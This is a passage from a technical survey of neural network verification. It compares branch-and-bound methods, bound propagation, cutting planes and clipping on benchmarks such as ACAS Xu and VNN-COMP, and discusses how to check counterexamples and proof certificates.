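In the example, this score leads BaBSR to split the worse neuron. The first neuron has r = 0.75, ν = −1 and b = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.375. The second has r = 0.25, ν = 1 and b = −0.5, which gives 0.25, so BaBSR splits the first. The estimate for that neuron was negative, meaning it predicted that the bound would fall, but taking the absolute value turned it into a high score. BaBSR's quick update of the intermediate bounds does not help, because it still uses the full range of x. The bound stays at −0.125 in both halves, so the search has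 to split the second neuron in each, creating six subproblems when two would have been enough.

Bunel and colleagues knew that the scores could mislead, so BaBSR switches to another rule, such as a random choice, when all of them are close to zero. It also delays splitting in the convolutional layer with the sparsest connections, where splits rarely improved the overall bound. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call the scores coarse approximations and describe later rules that use them only to draw up a shortlist of candidate splits.

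### Few subproblems with tight bounds: the ACAS Xu test

Bunel and colleagues compared the methods on 188 ACAS Xu properties, with a two-hour limit on each. Reluplex, the best of the existing tools, solved 79.26%. BaBSB solved 98.40% within one hour and reached Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the older tools. Reluplex and Planet used GLPK, a free LP solver, while the other methods used Gurobi, which is probably faster. In the other direction, the older tools were written in C++ and the new ones in Python, a slower language. The average time per subproblem nevertheless differs by far more than a change of LP solver is likely to explain:

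| Method | What it splits | Seconds per subproblem |
|---|---|---|
| BaB | the input with the widest range | 2.11 |
| BaBSB | the input with the best fast bound | 1.81 |
| reluBaB | the first unstable neuron | 1.69 |
| Reluplex | a neuron it has repaired often | 0.30 |
| MILP solver (Gurobi) | a δ that the solver chooses | 0.017 |
| Planet | a neuron, without preference | 0.0015 |

The first three methods spend nearly all of their time recomputing every intermediate bound by LP after each split. At average rates, BaBSB can examine only about 4,000 subproblems in two hours, compared with over 400,000 for the MILP solver and almost five million for Planet. BaBSB still solved more properties, so its bounds must have made most of those subproblems unnecessary.

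Recomputation helps so much here because the networks are deep. A loose bound in one layer enlarges the triangles there, which loosens the bounds in the next layer, and so on through all six layers. If the search shrinks the input box but keeps the old triangles, most of this error remains. Bunel and colleagues repeatedly shrank a box around the minimum of an ACAS Xu network and found that the lower bound rose much faster when they rebuilt the relaxation each time.

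BaB and BaBSB differ only in how they choose which input to halve, and BaBSB's method reduced the number of subproblems about tenfold. BaB splits inputs and reluBaB splits ReLUs, but they performed similarly. With such small input spaces, the kind of split mattered less than the quality of the bounds and the choice of where to split. Input splitting did help indirectly, by making it easy to use the fast bound to choose which input to halve.

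Tighter bounds do not speed up verification on every small network. Lemesle and colleagues checked four properties of a network with seven inputs and 75 hidden neurons that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms. With input splitting, their looser bounding method needed 14,124 analyses and took 95 seconds, while their tighter one needed only 4,576 but took 140 seconds. On ACAS Xu, the tighter method proved 138 properties instead of 133 and took less total time. An exact MILP encoding was the fastest on the mooring network, at 6 seconds, but proved only 22 of the ACAS Xu properties.

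### Convolutional networks reverse the result

For the 2020 paper, Bunel and colleagues trained a reduced version of a convolutional MNIST classifier, with 1,226 ReLUs instead of 4,804. They asked whether small changes to an image could alter its classification. They first tested the methods on properties that the MILP solver could settle within 100 seconds. In the same time, reluBaB, Planet and Reluplex solved none of them, while BaBSB solved some but fell well behind the MILP solver.

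The approach that had performed best on ACAS Xu was now too slow, because recomputing every intermediate bound takes up to two LPs per neuron. A single LP takes 0.17 seconds on the reduced network and more than 2 seconds on the full one, so the method may reach its time limit after only a handful of splits.

BaBSR does not solve these LPs. After a split, it sets the upper or lower bound of the split neuron's input to zero. It then updates the other intermediate bounds with the better of interval arithmetic and the fast bound, and solves a single LP for the lower bound on g. The looser bounds lead to more subproblems, but each takes much less time. With a limit of one hour per property, BaBSR did best overall on both networks.

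The MILP solver remained slightly ahead on the hardest properties of the reduced network. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's scores become unreliable after many splits. This would also explain why BaBSR won throughout on the full network, where each LP takes so long that the search makes at most a tenth as many splits as on the reduced network before time runs out. Both methods used the same loose intermediate bounds, so the comparison isolates the effect of the search. It does not show how BaBSR would compare with a MILP verifier that tightens its bounds first, as MIPVerify does.

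The MILP solver won clearly on TwinStream, a set of 81 small artificial problems. Each network contains two identical copies of a smaller network and subtracts one output from the other, so the result is always the same positive constant. Fixing a neuron in one copy also fixes its twin in the other, which BaBSR's score doesn't take into account. The two neurons in the worked example have a milder form of this problem, since both inputs rise with x. Among the methods that split neurons, BaBSR did badly because of its scores, and only reluBaB, which was held back by its computing time, did as badly. A compromise that recomputed only one layer by LP after each split did better than either. However, the networks have random weights, and Bunel and colleagues warn that they may not represent real ones.

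### Updating the bounds at lower cost

Most verifiers for large networks have since stopped recomputing every intermediate bound for each subproblem. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing implementations compute these bounds once, at the start, and then improve only the bound on the output. On one network with about 6,200 hidden neurons, a full update could take 10 seconds per subproblem.

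Zhou and colleagues propose two updates that need less computation. The first, relaxed clipping, uses the split to shrink the input box. It then re-evaluates the linear bounds the verifier has stored for each neuron, which takes 0.3 seconds on the same network. In the two-neuron example, the condition x + 0.5 ≤ 0 shrinks the box from [−1, 1] to [−1, −0.5]. Evaluating x − 0.5 on the smaller box shows that the second neuron is stable, which is all the full recomputation achieved in that half.

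The second update, complete clipping, takes longer. It keeps the exact constraint instead of a box around it, and solves a small optimisation problem for each neuron it tightens. When there are too many neurons, it uses BaBSR's scores to select the most important. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark with neuron splits, adding clipping to an existing verifier raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126 and cut the average time from 8.2 to 6.6 seconds.

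Both updates also work with input splits, where the constraint comes from the linear lower bound on g. The property already holds wherever this bound is positive, so the search can cut away that part of the box. The table shows the reduction in subproblems compared with no clipping, and the total time for the properties verified.

| Benchmark | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|
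| Stability of neural controllers | 35% fewer, 99 s | 96% fewer, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 56% fewer, 151 s | 79% fewer, 169 s |
| Networks used in computer systems | 39% fewer, 1,194 s | 52% fewer, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping left fewer subproblems than relaxed clipping on all three benchmarks, but it was faster only on the first, where it removed nearly all of them. On the third, it took more than twice as long.

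## Choosing a verifier today and checking its answer

The best verifiers have largely stopped solving an LP for every subproblem. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the top tools seem to be converging on branch and bound with bound propagation. Bound propagation passes linear bounds through the network's layers without an LP solver, and graphics processors (GPUs) can do this for many subproblems at once. α,β-CROWN, which has won the competition every year since 2021, is named after two sets of numbers that it adjusts to tighten these bounds.

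### Adjustable slopes and multipliers

The fast bound behind BaBSR is a form of bound propagation that fixes the slope of every line in advance. Where a larger h would raise g, the verifier needs a line below the ReLU. Any line h ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can search for the best α.

In the two-neuron example, f(x) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5) on [−1, 1], the first neuron's output is at least α(x + 0.5). The triangle limits the second neuron's output to (x + 1)/4. Together they give

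f(x) ≥ α(x + 0.5) − (x + 1)/4.

The earlier method fixes the slope at α = 0.75, which gives a lower bound of −0.375, at x = −1. With α = 0.25, the terms in x cancel and the bound is −0.125, the same as the LP bound.

The β values let the verifier account for splits without solving an LP. Suppose the search splits the first neuron and takes the half where its input is at most 0. The first output is then 0, which leaves f(x) ≥ −(x + 1)/4. Over the whole box the minimum of this bound is −0.5, at x = 1, but this half contains only inputs with x ≤ −0.5. The verifier therefore adds β(x + 0.5) to the right-hand side, with β ≥ 0. This term is never positive for inputs that satisfy the split, so the bound stays valid. For inputs that violate the split, the term is positive when β > 0 and raises the minimum. With β = 0.25 the bound is −0.125, which again matches the LP's.

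If the intermediate bounds stay fixed, the best α and β give the same bound as the triangle LP. In practice, the verifier takes only a limited number of gradient steps to improve α and β. It can stop early safely because the bound is valid at every step, but the result is usually a little looser than the LP's bound, so the search needs more subproblems.

The gain in speed is much larger than the loss in tightness. Zhou and colleagues compared Gurobi with their own GPU method for tightening neuron bounds under split constraints. Even when limited to ten iterations, Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round, with a mean error of 0.0007, while the GPU method took 0.0028 seconds, with a mean error of 0.00085. On ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN processed about 7.2 million subproblems in 281 seconds, or roughly 25,000 per second. BaBSB, the input-splitting method that recomputed every bound by LP, took 1.81 seconds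 per subproblem, though on older hardware.

### Stronger relaxations and cutting planes

More speed does not help much if the relaxation is so loose that the search has to split almost every neuron. The opposite strategy is to use a tighter relaxation than the triangle.

In 2020, Anderson and colleagues published a formulation that is stronger than the triangle relaxation because it uses the range of each input to a neuron as well as the range of their sum. For example, if h = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and both inputs are in [−1, 1], the triangle relaxation allows any h up to (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2. This limit is 1 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, where the ReLU outputs 0. The stronger formulation requires h ≤ x₁ + 1 and h ≤ x₂ + 1, and the second inequality forces h to 0 at that point. A neuron with n inputs can have 2ⁿ such inequalities, so a solver adds only those that its current solution violates.

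Multi-neuron relaxations constrain several outputs jointly. In the two-neuron example, x + 0.5 is always larger than x − 0.5, so the first output is never below the second. Adding this inequality to the LP raises its bound from −0.125 to 0 and proves the property without a split. A large network has too many groups of neurons to try them all, and most would not help.

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra inequality that removes part of the relaxation but no possible counterexample. GCP-CROWN adds cuts, which can come from a MILP solver, to bound propagation and gives each one a multiplier, much like β. BICCOS derives cuts from the search. When the search discards a subproblem, no counterexample can have that subproblem's combination of neuron phases. BICCOS expresses this as an inequality that also tightens other subproblems.

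Zhou and colleagues ran these methods on the same networks. The table gives the share of images proved robust and the mean time per proof. The last column is the upper bound on that share, because the remaining images are either misclassified or successfully attacked.

| Network | No cuts (β-CROWN) | Cuts from a MILP solver | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0%, 4.3 s | 71.5%, 6.6 s | 76.0%, 6.9 s | 76.5% |
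| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5%, 5.3 s | 48.5%, 4.8 s | 48.5%, 3.9 s | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.0%, 4.0 s | 47.5%, 10.5 s | 48.0%, 9.0 s | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.0%, 8.3 s | 49.5%, 12.2 s | 51.0%, 10.8 s | 65.0% |

Adding cuts increased the number of images verified on all four networks and also shortened the mean time on the second. Each mean includes only the images that the method verified, so a method that also verifies difficult images can look slower than it is.

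On the last network, adding clipping to BICCOS raised the share to 51.5%. The adversarial accuracy on these images is therefore between 51.5% and 65.0%, and a report should give that range. Counting the undecided images as failures would understate robustness, and leaving them out of the total would make the result look more certain than it is.

### When a tighter bound saves time

Complete clipping can make verification faster or slower. The table compares it with α,β-CROWN without clipping on the same three benchmarks as before: lsnc (neural controllers), ACAS Xu and nn4sys (computer systems).

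| Benchmark | Subproblems | Reduction | Increase in time per subproblem | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million → 5.3 million | 27-fold | 20-fold | 115 s → 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million → 1.5 million | 4.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 281 s → 169 s |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million → 2.1 million | 2.1-fold | 3.7-fold | 1,581 s → 2,846 s |

On nn4sys, clipping increased the total time because it added more time per subproblem than the smaller search saved. It also couldn't verify any additional instances, since α,β-CROWN had already verified all 194. The times without clipping are marked the same way as results taken from the 2024 competition, so part of the difference may come from hardware.

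On harder problems, α,β-CROWN needed clipping to finish in time. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove, within three days, that a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable over a large range of states. α,β-CROWN ran out of time without clipping, but finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping (2.6 billion subproblems) and in 22 hours with complete clipping (1.1 billion). For an even larger range, it finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours.

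### Planning the splits in advance

The best trade-off varies by instance, and a verifier can try to estimate it before searching. *FocusBranch* does this for attacks that may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. An attacker who may change five pixels in a 28 by 28 image can choose from about 2.4 trillion sets of pixels.

Each subproblem specifies a set of pixels and the minimum number of them that must change. Bound propagation yields a linear function of the pixels whose worst case is easy to find. The verifier picks the most damaging pixels in the set until it reaches that minimum, then uses the remaining allowed changes on the most damaging pixels left in the image.

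The search can split by fixing one more pixel as changed or by replacing the set with smaller, overlapping sets that together cover every case. Before the search starts, FocusBranch samples subproblems of different kinds, measures how often the bound succeeds and how long it takes, and picks the plan with the shortest predicted time.

Across 13 image classifiers and budgets of three to six pixels, the tool verified 2,799 of 3,189 candidate instances. Of the 740 instances with a budget of five that both it and the best earlier tool attempted, it verified 641 and the earlier tool verified 375. On one network, it verified 61 of 70 images when it could both fix one pixel at a time and divide sets, 49 when it could only fix pixels, and 56 when it could only divide sets.

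Some of FocusBranch's advantage came from the hardware rather than the branching, because it processes subproblems in batches and the earlier tool cannot. When both ran on one GPU without parallel processing, FocusBranch still completed more proofs on fully connected networks (292 against 197), but slightly fewer on convolutional ones (140 against 155).

### Where MILP still helps

A pure MILP encoding of the same few-pixel problem verified none of the convolutional instances. It verified 1,245 instances on the fully connected networks, while FocusBranch verified 1,599.

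MILP did better as a last resort. When FocusBranch cannot split any further, only the few chosen pixels still vary, and it passes this small problem to Gurobi. α,β-CROWN was ten times slower on average at solving these problems on the smallest network, the only one for which *FocusBranch* reports the comparison.

α,β-CROWN itself uses a MILP encoding for some smaller networks, with intermediate bounds from propagation. This is the same division of labour as in MIPVerify, except that propagation now replaces the LPs. For a small network that faster methods leave undecided, a MILP solver is therefore still worth trying.

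### What the competition results say

At VNN-COMP 2025, α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 points out of 1,600 in the main track. It decided 2,575 instances, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. NeuralSAT decided 2,437 and PyRAT 2,092.

On each benchmark, the best tool receives 100 points however many instances it leaves open, so α,β-CROWN's near-perfect score does not mean that it solved nearly everything. In their own tests, Zhou and colleagues proved 131 of 200 properties on the CIFAR-100 benchmark with their strongest combination. At most 168 could be true, so some of the remaining 37 may be beyond current methods. On the Tiny ImageNet benchmark, which has slightly larger images, they proved 144 out of a possible 157.

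The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools on 3,618 instances, according to Ladner and colleagues. The first six were:

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | Bound propagation and branch and bound on GPUs |
| Vibecheck | – | 2 | Similar, combined with set-based methods and MILP |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | Propagates sets of values; splits inputs or neurons |
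| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | Combines network bounds with clause learning from logic solvers |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | Computes exact or approximate sets of reachable outputs |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | Propagates sets on GPUs; splits inputs and neurons |

A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, came ninth. It runs an attack, then bound propagation with adjustable slopes, and stops if neither gives an answer. Trying these two methods first on a new network is sensible because it shows which instances need a full search.

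The overall ranking is a weak guide to any single application. In the competition results that Zhou and colleagues collected for ACAS Xu, nnenum proved 139 properties in 213 seconds in 2021 and α,β-CROWN proved 138 in 281 seconds in 2024, but nnenum came eleventh overall in 2026. Results on the benchmark closest to one's own network are more informative. Practical limits also matter. PyRAT is closed source, NNV and CORA need MATLAB, and α,β-CROWN needs a Gurobi licence for some problems.

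The benchmarks cover image and malware classification, aircraft advisories, controller stability, power grids and database indexes. A new specification format also allows properties that compare several networks or several runs of one network. The largest network, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters, but its 2026 benchmark contains only 18 instances. Some of these allow just one pixel to change.

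Language models are much further from what verifiers can handle. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 175 billion, over two million times as many. In one benchmark, a language model turns sentences into numbers, but the proofs cover only the separate small classifier that takes those numbers as input, which has 30 inputs and 128 hidden ReLUs.

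### Checking a counterexample

A user can easily check a counterexample by confirming that the input lies in the allowed region and then running it through the real network. The check is necessary because solvers work with tolerances. Bunel and colleagues found that encodings with large constants, and encodings that require only a feasible point, sometimes produced false counterexamples.

By default, Gurobi accepts a δ within 0.00001 of a whole number, so under the big-M constraint h ≤ uδ, a neuron that should be off can still output 0.1 if u is 10,000. If u is 1.5, the error is at most 0.000015. A solver that looks for any point with g ≤ 0 may likewise stop at one where g is slightly positive. Anyone publishing results should therefore state the tolerances, as Lomuscio and Maganti did.

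Running the network does not always show whether a counterexample is valid. At VNN-COMP 2025, rounding made some counterexamples violate the property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues scored the tools twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 0.000001. Adding the tolerance raised the number of answers counted as wrong from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 0 to 19 for NNV. A tolerance can make a true property look false because an input that only nearly violates the property then counts as a counterexample.

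The 2026 rules address this by specifying which software evaluates the network and requiring the input to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer does not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on numerical details.

### Checking a proof

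A single run cannot confirm a proof, and the competition does not fully check proofs either. It accepts a claim that a property holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which estimates output ranges from samples, is openly unsound when it reports that a property holds. Under the zero-tolerance rule, it still received credit for 1,122 such answers in 2025, the third-highest total. NNV can also return guarantees that are only probabilistic. A user therefore needs to know which method produced a "verified" result before relying on it.

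Comparing tools can expose errors. *FocusBranch* reports that auto_LiRPA, a widely used library for bound propagation, certified some few-pixel instances for which other tools had found counterexamples. The method was sound, but the code treated every input as lying between 0 and 1, even when the user had specified another range. Agreement between tools is weaker evidence of correctness when they share code, and both α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple build on auto_LiRPA.

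Another simple test is to try the verifier on problems with known answers, such as the competition's SAT ReLU benchmark, which encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas as networks. It is also simple to run the network on sample inputs and check that every neuron stays within its computed bounds, as the tool ACT does. A single value outside the bounds reveals an error, but passing the test does not rule one out.

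Floating-point rounding can make a verifier's answer wrong in two ways. First, the verifier rounds its own calculations, so a computed lower bound just above zero may really be negative. Rounding outwards, so that every interval still contains the exact result, prevents this error. PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness on ordinary processors, but not on GPUs. Second, most verifiers analyse the network as a mathematical function rather than the program that runs it. A correct proof about the function may not hold for the program if the margin is smaller than the program's rounding error, so a proof with a larger margin is safer.

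Proof certificates deal with the first gap. The verifier records its splits and the multipliers behind each bound, and a much simpler program checks them in exact arithmetic without repeating the search. For the two-neuron example, a certificate could record the split on the second neuron, with its lower bounds of 0 and 1. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every possibility, that each bound is valid and that both exceed −0.1. A certificate must also prove any intermediate bounds it uses.

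*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) takes this approach with rational numbers, which computers can store without rounding. VNN-COMP does not yet require proofs, but its organisers named this as a long-term goal in 2025. Size is one obstacle, because a certificate must cover every subproblem the search discarded, and the quadrotor proof had over a billion subproblems in total. Tighter bounds would help even where they save no search time, because they leave fewer subproblems to store and check.
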